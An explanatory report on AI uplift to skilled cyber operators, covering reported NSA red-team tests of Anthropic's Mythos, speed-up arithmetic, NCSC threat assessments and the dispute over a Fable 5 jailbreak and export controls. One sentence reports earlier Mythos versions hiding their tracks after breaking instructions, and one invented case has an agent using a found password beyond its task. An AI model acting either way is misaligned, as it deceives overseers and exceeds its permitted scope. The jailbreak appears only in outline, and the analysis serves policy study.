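# AI that speeds up skilled cyber and military operators as a national-security risk

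## The NSA tests of 2026 and the terms of the dispute

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminal groups rely on operators, the trained people who break into computer networks, defend them or pick military targets. AI models now help operators write code, search software for flaws and sort intelligence. A model can let a hostile team do more in the same time even if it never attacks anything by itself. Governments, AI developers and security researchers disagree over whether that speed-up is a national-security risk in its own right, and over how to measure it.

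In June 2026 the disagreement came to include a concrete case, a set of tests at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the US agency that spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks. Its red teams, groups authorised to attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos against classified systems.

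### The remark and its correction

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding security flaws for a general release. Instead, the company gave access to vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which later grew to roughly 150 members in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA was already using Mythos Preview, the first version, in April, according to two people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

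On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", "not in weeks but in hours". He gave General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. Warner brought up the tests to argue for faster testing of new models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. At the same hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked witnesses about chip sales to China and the debts of AI companies, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

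Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, quoted the remark in an article, and it spread across social media, often as a claim that the NSA itself had confirmed a break-in. The timing helped it spread, because the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models a day after the hearing, and many readers took Warner's words as the explanation. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* mentioned that this was an authorised red-team exercise, but still described a model "autonomously compromising" some of the best-protected infrastructure in the world, if the claim held up.

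On 21 June Joshi wrote on X that he had quoted Warner accurately but should have added caveats, since the result surely depended on using Mythos alongside other tools and under very particular conditions. He then added that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood General Rudd, who had spoken of hours rather than weeks but was describing a red-team exercise on internal networks.

Two days later, KIRO 7 published *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report with a narrower claim. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Identifying a vulnerability means finding a flaw in the software. "Broke into" implies that someone also exploited the flaw, which means using it to gain something, such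 as control of the machine.

The fullest description of the set-up comes from Dustin Volz and Julian E. Barnes of the New York Times. Officials told them that the red teams consisted of NSA analysts, who used Mythos in a highly tailored environment that an adversary would be extremely unlikely to replicate. The analysts began inside classified NSA systems, which have no connection to the wider internet and can be reached only from certain computers. An outside attacker would first have to get that far. Volz and Barnes also reported that the results stunned people at the agency, even though their expectations were already high. The corrected account is therefore of a skilled team that got impressive help from a model, rather than an AI that broke in from outside.

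### What nobody measured

The NSA has published no measured speed-up. It declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the public knows about the tests only from a senator's recollection of what a general told him and from anonymous officials. The claim of "hours, not weeks" lacks most of the details that a measurement needs. Nobody has said how many systems the teams tried, how many analysts worked on them, or whether the timing ended when they found a flaw or when they had control of a machine. The source of the "weeks" figure is also unknown. It may be the time the same analysts had needed on the same networks with their older tools, or a general's sense of how long such work usually takes.

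A better comparison was possible because the red teams, as the official told Joshi, were authorized to use Mythos through Project Glasswing and then lost that authority under the export controls. The same people then had the same networks to test without the model. The NSA has not released any records it may have kept of how the work went before, during and after the teams had access. The agency does appear to make comparisons of this kind. According to Curry's May 2026 report, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, it had reportedly been running Mythos on Microsoft software and comparing the process with its other tools.

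The nearest public figures come from Anthropic, and understanding them requires two terms. A zero-day is a software flaw for which no fix exists yet. The Next Web (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old bug that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that some systems have not yet patched. Speed is especially useful for attacking n-days. When a vendor publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and write a program (an exploit) that attacks unpatched machines, but the attack works only until their owners install the update.

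Anthropic's own red team measured how long Mythos took to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws had become public in January and February 2026. The results appeared in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The first demonstration exploit for a Windows flaw took 31 minutes. Mythos crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

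These numbers are much better evidence than a remark at a hearing, though they come from the company that sells the model. They measure how long the model took, not how much it speeds up a person. Calculating that speed-up would require knowing how long a capable specialist takes on the same 21 flaws with and without Mythos.

### Uplift and its two kinds

The NSA story does not report uplift, which is the improvement in what a person achieves with an AI model, compared with the same person using the tools they would otherwise have. The person has to be the same because a good team with a model will beat a poor team without one, however little the model helps. In the NSA tests, the analysts were experts, had other tools, and started from inside the network. Each of these factors explains part of the result, and the remainder is the uplift from Mythos.

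The second half, "the tools they would otherwise have", is harder to specify because it varies. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper and openly available models may already do much of what Mythos does. If so, Mythos gives less uplift to an operator who has been using those models than to one who has been working by hand.

Uplift comes in two kinds. Capability uplift lets someone do a task they could not do before. Throughput uplift lets someone do a task they could already do faster, more cheaply or more often. For a single task, throughput uplift in speed is a simple ratio, the time without the model divided by the time with it:

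speed-up = T(without) / T(with)

A job that used to take fifteen working days and now takes one has a speed-up of fifteen. This ratio can't be calculated for capability uplift, because the person would never have finished the job without the model.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which task is measured. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 days, ten of them spent finding a usable flaw. If a model cuts those ten days to a few hours, flaw-finding becomes far faster, but the whole intrusion still takes about 20 days, a speed-up of about 1.5. The official's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for this reason, as does the fact that the NSA teams did not have to gain initial access.

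When time and money are limited, a large enough gain in throughput can work like a new capability. An account on X named IRIS C2, whose author claims to know many members of US government red teams, gave an example during the June argument. A red team learns that a router inside a classified network has a recently published flaw. Before Mythos, the author wrote, the team usually lacked the time and money to write a reliable exploit for it; with Mythos, it can write one fairly quickly. The claim is unverified. Some of those teams could presumably have written the exploit given a few spare months, so this is throughput uplift. But in practice they didn't, and the router's owner would notice no difference between an attacker who lacks the skill and one who lacks the time.

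From the available evidence, the NSA tests look more like throughput uplift than capability uplift, because "hours, not weeks" compares two speeds for something the teams could already do. There was capability uplift as well if Rudd's "weeks" was only a figure of speech and some of those systems had withstood every earlier red team, but there isn't enough public information to tell.

The same kind of operator also works against foreign networks. The NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers are reportedly placed at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, but it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. A model that speeds up a red team's work on its own network will speed up much of the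 same work on a foreign one, and a hostile agency with a comparable model would benefit in the same way.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

TechSpot's use of "autonomously" raised a different issue. The word has two senses, and people arguing about risk often switch between them. It can mean autonomous execution, in which a human gives an AI system a task and the system carries out many steps without further human input, or unsanctioned action, in which the system does something that no human ordered or permitted.

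Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* describes both autonomous execution and unsanctioned action. It names autonomous execution, specifically the ability to exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, as the biggest difference between Mythos and earlier models. It also reports that Anthropic's red team caught earlier versions of Mythos trying to cover their tracks after violating human instructions. This was unsanctioned action, and would have been even if it had taken one step and two seconds. A system can also work alone all night and do only what its user asked for.

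An action is "sanctioned" here if the person directing the agent ordered it, whether or not it is legal. If a criminal tells an agent to encrypt a hospital's files and it does so, the action is sanctioned.

Four invented cases show how the terms fit together.

- A novice who has never written malicious code asks a chatbot for a program that steals passwords, and gets one that works. This is capability uplift. The chatbot answers questions and the novice does the rest, so there is no autonomy in either sense.
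- An intrusion specialist who has written such programs for years uses a coding assistant to draft the next one in an afternoon instead of a week. This is throughput uplift, again without autonomy: she reads each piece of code and decides what to do with it.
- The same specialist now directs twenty agents, AI systems that can run commands and use software tools over many steps. She gives each agent one target in the morning and reads the results in the evening. The throughput uplift is much larger, because it comes through autonomous execution, but every target is one that she chose.
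- An agent has the task of testing one company's server. It finds a password there and uses it to log in to a supplier's machine, which nobody had put within its task. This is unsanctioned action. Uplift is the wrong measure for it, since no operator was trying to get into the supplier's machine.

The NSA tests fall somewhere between the case of a specialist with an assistant and that of a specialist with twenty agents. The analysts chose the networks and had permission to attack them, and no official has described Mythos as doing anything it was not meant to do. Nobody has said how much it did on its own between human instructions. An assessor who looked only for unsanctioned action would have had nothing to report, even though the exercise impressed some of the world's most experienced intrusion specialists.

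Military planning fits the same scheme. Decision-support software gathers, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a human. An officer who uses it to review possible targets may get through many more targets in a shift, which is throughput uplift with a human still making the decisions, at least formally.

### Three views of the risk

The day before the Associated Press report, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI models could sharply change cyber threats within months by helping attackers and defenders move faster, Defense One reported. People who accept that operators are getting faster draw three different conclusions from it.

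Some argue that faster operators are a danger in themselves, because a trained team that gets much more done with a model's help can reach more targets before defenders have patched, even if the model never acts alone.

Some people count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models make possible. They argue that a speed-up operators could get elsewhere is no reason to treat a particular model as dangerous.

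Those who set the threshold at autonomy argue that the number of skilled people limits the harm as long as attacks need them, so the serious danger begins when an AI system can complete an attack without human involvement.

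## The view that faster operators are a danger in themselves

People who hold this view argue that a shortage of skilled intrusion specialists has protected many poorly defended organisations. Each specialist's working hours are limited, and most organisations have never had to face one. If a model lets each specialist do more, some of that protection disappears, even when the model only does what its user asks and teaches that user nothing new.

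Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the GCHQ spy agency that advises on cyber defence, comes close to this position. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, states its view in a sentence that does not mention autonomy: AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate.

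### Which attackers gain most, according to the NCSC

The NCSC has published assessments of AI and cyber attacks since January 2024, and its view of who benefits has changed. Its analysts use fixed phrases to express ranges of probability. "Almost certain" is near the top of the scale, and "realistic possibility" ranks below "likely".

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant. They cover five kinds of work, including reconnaissance (researching a target), social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in the same network) and exfiltration (copying data out of the network).

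| Work | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers, criminals and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
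| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The only "significant" rating went to the least skilled group, for social engineering. Chatbots could already write a convincing lure without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. The NCSC expected AI to help much less with malware and exploits. It wrote that this work would continue to rely on human expertise, so any limited uplift would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. But in the table, novices get a moderate uplift in tools and organised crime a minimal one. The words "from low base" may explain part of the mismatch, because a novice can improve a lot and still have little skill.

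By May 2025 the emphasis had shifted from deceiving people to attacking software. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It said that in the near term only highly capable states had the money, training data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Novices would still benefit, partly by buying tools as a service from skilled criminals who got around the safeguards on available models.

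Eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the NCSC's analysts thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. They still expected more frequent and more intense intrusions, so they were forecasting a growing threat from specialists who work with machines.

The newest edition, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared on 3 November 2026 alongside the agency's annual review. It covers threat trends and projections to 2028, and now puts states first. According to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), China, Russia and others are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028 to pursue their geopolitical goals, and the agency considers it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, called China "best positioned" to use AI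 against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that financially motivated criminal hackers will use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. A month later, the agency's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* extended the warning to "all organisations".

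The focus moved from novices towards skilled attackers, but by less than it appears. The 2024 ratings compare each group with its own starting point, while the later judgements are about who can do the most with AI. Even in 2024, the NCSC considered highly capable states best placed for advanced operations. The bigger change is in what models are good at. Help with writing fluent emails mostly benefits people who wrote bad ones, while help with finding software flaws benefits people who know how to exploit them, the skilled operators this view is about.

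The assessments draw on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them. They also use "uplift" for any kind of improvement, without separating new abilities from greater speed. They do not estimate how many hours a model saves.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the view goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled working hours limit how many hostile operations there are and how good they are.
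2. The model saves skilled hours.
3. Attackers put the saved hours into more operations or better ones.
4. Targets cannot absorb the additional pressure.

If all four premises hold, more attacks will succeed or the successful ones will do more damage. However, there is a serious objection to each premise.

### Whether skilled hours are the limit

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, calls the shortage of skilled attackers "attacker scarcity". Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. It faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the people capable of one have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. Large companies also benefit from the shortage, because they can plan for a small number of serious attempts.

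The objection is that most attackers do not need rare experts. Constantin reported that most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest review year used known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password does not need an exploit specialist, so making specialists faster does not affect that kind of attack.

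Familiar methods still take work, though. Attackers have to find the exposed system or write the email, then do something useful with the access. Tom Lovell, of the IT services company Infinity Group, told ITPro that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can search for such openings. Horne made a similar argument at the launch of the annual review. He thinks incidents could surge because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale, and he does not think AI has created new ways to attack.

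This reply rescues the premise by making it less specific. Ordinary crime is limited by labour in general, much of it not very skilled. Expert hours limit a smaller group of operations, such as spying on well-defended networks or breaking into up-to-date phones. That group includes many of the operations that worry governments most.

### How many hours a model can save

Irregular argues that models are now speeding up the steps where attackers used to get stuck. A model can reduce the effort an intrusion takes without being able to carry out every step. Tests that only measure whether a model can complete an entire attack will miss this, a fault that Irregular calls an "autonomy-first bias".

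Irregular's main example is a test called Spell Bound, in which a service checks digital signatures using an unusual scheme. The model must work out the disguised mathematics, find the flaw and then forge signatures with very little computing power. Irregular says that, until recently, tasks like this separated frontier models from real experts. But the company has not published how long a specialist takes on Spell Bound with and without a model, or any other measured saving in time or money. Solving a hard exercise suggests that a model might save an expert time, though how much depends on the rest of the expert's job.

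The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an operation takes 100 operator-hours, and a model does 60 of them five times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 12 and the other 40 stay as they were, so the operation now takes 52 hours. The gain is 100/52, or 1.92 times. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If p is the share of the work that the model speeds up, and s is the speed-up on that share, then:

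overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the model cut 60 hours of a 100-hour operation to zero, the other 40 would remain, so the operation could be at most 2.5 times faster. The following figures use the same operation and change only the number of hours the model helps with.

| Hours the model helps with | Total hours at five times the speed | Gain | Gain at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
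| 30 | 76 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 52 | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 36 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 90 | 28 | 3.57 | 10 |

A model that helps with 80 hours of an operation's work at five times the speed saves 64 hours, while an infinitely fast model that helps with only 60 hours of it saves 60. Anyone assessing whether a new model is more dangerous should therefore look at which additional steps it can help with, as well as how fast it is at the old ones.

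Sceptics can cite this result. The calculations above also leave out the time operators spend checking the model's output. Ten hours of checking would raise the total in the first example from 52 to 62 hours and reduce the gain to 1.61.

The first of two good answers is that a 1.92-fold speedup is still large. A small team with 5,200 working hours a year could run 52 operations at 100 hours each, or 100 operations at 52 hours each.

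The other answer is that this use of Amdahl's law treats all 100 hours as interchangeable, and in a real team they may not be. Suppose 60 of the hours belong to one exploit specialist whom the team cannot replace, and the other 40 to people who are easy to hire. If a model cuts the specialist's time on each operation from 60 hours to 12, the specialist can support five times as many operations, and the team can reach that number if it hires enough people for the remaining work. This is the best reason to take Irregular's point about bottlenecks seriously, but evidence is still missing on which people in real attacking teams are short of time and how a model changes their workload.

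### How speed becomes capability

The model lets a team do more of what it already did. Because budgets are limited, the added speed can also let the team take on work it couldn't afford before.

Suppose a team has the skill to write an exploit, but the job would take 200 hours and the team can spare only 40. If AI makes the team four times faster, the job still takes 50 hours, but at five times faster it takes 40 and the team has enough time. Gains in speed can therefore have no visible effect for a while and then suddenly make a new kind of operation possible, even though no one on the team has learned anything new.

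The red teams in IRIS C2's router example were in this position because they rarely had the resources to write the exploit. According to the same author, they also couldn't produce a high-quality implant, a program that stays on the router and preserves access, but with Mythos they can now do both. If that is accurate, the teams crossed two thresholds at once.

The bottleneck limit applies here as well. If the model cannot help with 40 of the 200 hours, such as those spent testing on real equipment, then working five times faster on the other 160 cuts the job to 72 hours, which is still over the 40-hour budget. The job would fit only if those 160 hours fell to zero. Whether a model pushes a team over a threshold therefore depends a lot on the details of the task, and an average speed-up across many tasks can hide the few cases where it does.

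Profit-seeking criminals also have a threshold for choosing targets. If an operator-hour costs £100, a 100-hour operation costs £10,000, and they will leave alone any target with a lower expected return. If the operation takes 52 hours, it costs £5,200, and targets worth between £5,200 and £10,000 become profitable. This is how Irregular's 50-person company becomes worth attacking. The calculation excludes the price of the model and the risk of arrest, which would raise both figures.

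### Whether attackers would use the saved hours to attack

A faster team may not carry out more attacks. An intelligence agency works from a list of things its government wants to know, and it may run short of targets worth the trouble. Each time it uses a zero-day, someone may notice, and once the vendor fixes the flaw, the agency may lose access everywhere it relied on it. A careful agency will therefore ration a zero-day even if it was easy to find. Criminals still have to turn access into money, which means negotiating with victims, collecting the ransom and laundering it.

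For intelligence agencies, I think the reply is fairly strong.

An agency with a short list of targets can use the saved hours to break into the harder ones or stay hidden for longer. It also has less reason to hold back an exploit to keep it secret if the exploit is easy to replace. An agency with more stolen data than its analysts can read benefits from sorting through it faster. The NCSC expected in 2024 that AI would let attackers pick out valuable material faster, making their attacks more damaging.

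The reply works less well for criminals. Suppose the team that went from 52 operations a year to 100 is a ransomware gang, and it can collect and launder payments from only 60 victims. Its income then rises by about 15 per cent instead of 92. It could choose richer victims or pay other criminals to handle the money, but faster attacks no longer lead directly to more harm. The NCSC's ransomware forecasts cover access and malware, but not collecting or laundering payments.

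### Whether targets can absorb more attacks

Horne was pessimistic because, he said, many British organisations were already failing to keep up. He described systems still in use after their makers had stopped supporting them, upgrades that managers had postponed to save money, and a lack of monitoring, Infosecurity Magazine reported. His agency sent 110,000 notifications and alerts in response to a single group of flaws, known as PHP2Shell. Some equipment is hard to fix even when its owner is willing. The energy sector, for example, still runs old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro.

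Defenders also have little time to fix flaws. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028. Irregular expects the first failures inside organisations to come from overloaded staff. Analysts have to sort through every alert, so a rise in attacks and false alarms can wear them out before any single attack defeats the technical defences.

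The obvious objection is that defenders have AI too. The NCSC has acknowledged since 2024 that better detection and more secure design will offset some of the effect. In a pilot, its Project DROMOS used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The British government has put £60 million into the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million into a centre for tracking vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Even Irregular, which thinks attackers gain more, argues that each layer of defence lowers the attacker's return on further effort.

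People who worry about faster operators answer that these benefits will reach defenders unevenly. In 2025 the NCSC said there was only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. Attackers can look for the systems that fall behind, while a defender has to protect every part of a network. Amdahl's law also limits defenders. A model may find hundreds of potential flaws in an afternoon, but people still have to confirm them, write the fixes and install them on machines that a hospital or power station cannot easily switch off.

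Policy could change this premise more than any other. The NCSC warned that critical systems may become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag or stay the same. That condition already seems to hold for neglected systems, but it is much less clear that it holds for organisations that patch quickly and use the same models on their own code.

### Spyware vendors

Spyware vendors are private companies that sell tools for breaking into phones and other devices and extracting data. The argument that faster operators are a danger in themselves applies unusually well to these vendors, because their business depends on skilled people spending hours developing exploits. A vendor that works faster does not run out of targets, because its customers choose them, and those customers pay by invoice.

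In May 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that AI would make the commercial spyware market more dangerous. Spyware vendors depend on a steady supply of zero-day flaws, and in 2025 they topped Google's list of groups exploiting such flaws, ahead of states such as China. These flaws are hard to find, which has limited the market, especially for Apple's iOS, where only a handful of vendors can maintain the necessary talent. NSO Group, one of the best-known vendors, reportedly kept several exploits in stock and switched to another when a company patched the flaw it was using.

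The Atlantic Council expects AI to spread spyware by three routes: moderately skilled vendors could expand their operations, new companies could enter the market with less capital, and people outside the industry could operate tools that used to require an expert. The first route is throughput uplift and the third is capability uplift for the buyer, so saving one group time can give another group new abilities.

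Cheaper development would also weaken sanctions, which work partly by making a vendor unprofitable. For example, a hypothetical vendor spends £10 million a year, mostly on exploits, and earns £12 million. Sanctions that cut its sales by a third reduce its income to £8 million, so it loses money. If AI had cut its costs to £5 million, it would still make a profit of £3 million under the same sanctions.

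That example depends on prices staying steady. If every vendor's costs fall and new vendors enter the market, competition should push prices down, and some companies may be no better protected against sanctions than before. The Atlantic Council also notes that states might develop their own tools and buy less. That would hurt the vendors without making their customers' victims any safer.

The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. To show that spyware is already spreading, the Atlantic Council cites Coruna and DarkSword, two sophisticated iOS exploit kits that reached organised criminals and others outside the usual market. But it does not show that AI helped build the kits or made them easier to operate, and criminals can also get such tools through theft or resale. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day that hackers had discovered and exploited with AI. This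 is more relevant, but a single case cannot show that a vendor's costs have fallen.

The Atlantic Council recommends maintaining the sanctions, funding defensive AI, and moving faster to memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, which prevent whole classes of the flaws that spyware relies on. That move would make each exploit take vendors more hours to develop, with or without an AI model.

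## The view that only the gain over existing tools counts

By 2026, a hostile team that could not get the newest model could still subscribe to several older ones and download others for free. Few attackers would go back to working by hand, so people who count only marginal risk object to comparing an operator who has the new model with one who works by hand.

Suppose a new model makes an expert 2.0 times as fast as she would be without AI, and the models she can already get make her 1.8 times as fast. The marginal gain from the new model is:

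2.0 / 1.8 = 1.11

A 100-hour operation takes a skilled operator 55.6 hours with the older models and 50 hours with the new one. On this view, the release accounts for only 5.6 of the 50 hours she saves, because she would have saved the other 44.4 with the older models.

### The 2024 argument over open models

The idea became prominent in AI policy during a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. After publishing the weights, a developer can no longer monitor users or recall the model, and some people wanted to restrict such releases. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant question was how much risk open models added beyond existing technology, such as search engines and closed models.

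Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other kinds of misuse, and found the research too limited to say how large the marginal risk was. This result doesn't show that the risk was small, although people who cite the framework against restrictions sometimes use it that way.

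### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the same reasoning became central to a dispute over a closed model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

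On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had received no earlier warning.

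The export-control directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials wanted this result all along. He said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the government had used an export rule to stop Americans from using the model too.

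Two days later, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the controls, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Their open letter relied on marginal risk. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce what the jailbreak reports had shown, and that the controls did not cover OpenAI's comparable Daybreak product. They also warned that defenders would lose a tool they needed.

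On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said these included looking for security risks in its models and telling the government about malicious activity.

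### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the directive, described the flaws in the demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said the findings gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". On 30 June the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

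If those results are right, the marginal capability uplift from this jailbreak was zero. However, Anthropic had a stake in the outcome because its product was off the market, and it chose which models to test and ran the tests itself. It reported only whether each model could produce the result, not how long each one took or how many attempts it needed. A weaker model that succeeds on the twentieth try can match Fable 5 in such a test and still take up most of an operator's day, so the results cannot rule out some throughput uplift.

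The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic gave her the researchers' report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code containing publicly listed flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She thought the model had done the kind of defensive work that security teams do every day, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

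Moussouris also signed the open letter, and Anthropic had picked her to read the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted. Her account supports Anthropic's on the main point, but she did not say she had run the other models herself.

Anthropic and the letter's signatories agree that the jailbreak added little, but they disagree about how capable the model is. The signatories deny that Mythos-class models are uniquely good at hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk of Mythos 5 without its safeguards could still be large, because the company's tests covered only one narrow jailbreak.

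### The government's reasons

Anthropic said the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. The government had not published the letter, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, so people knew its reasons mostly second-hand.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the jailbreak had broken the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon has to count as serious, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says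 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to the company denied any refusal.

Semafor reported that another motive was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models, and that the letter did not go through interagency review because the rules did not require it. Nobody outside the government can check the evaluation. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic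 Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations shortly before the directive.

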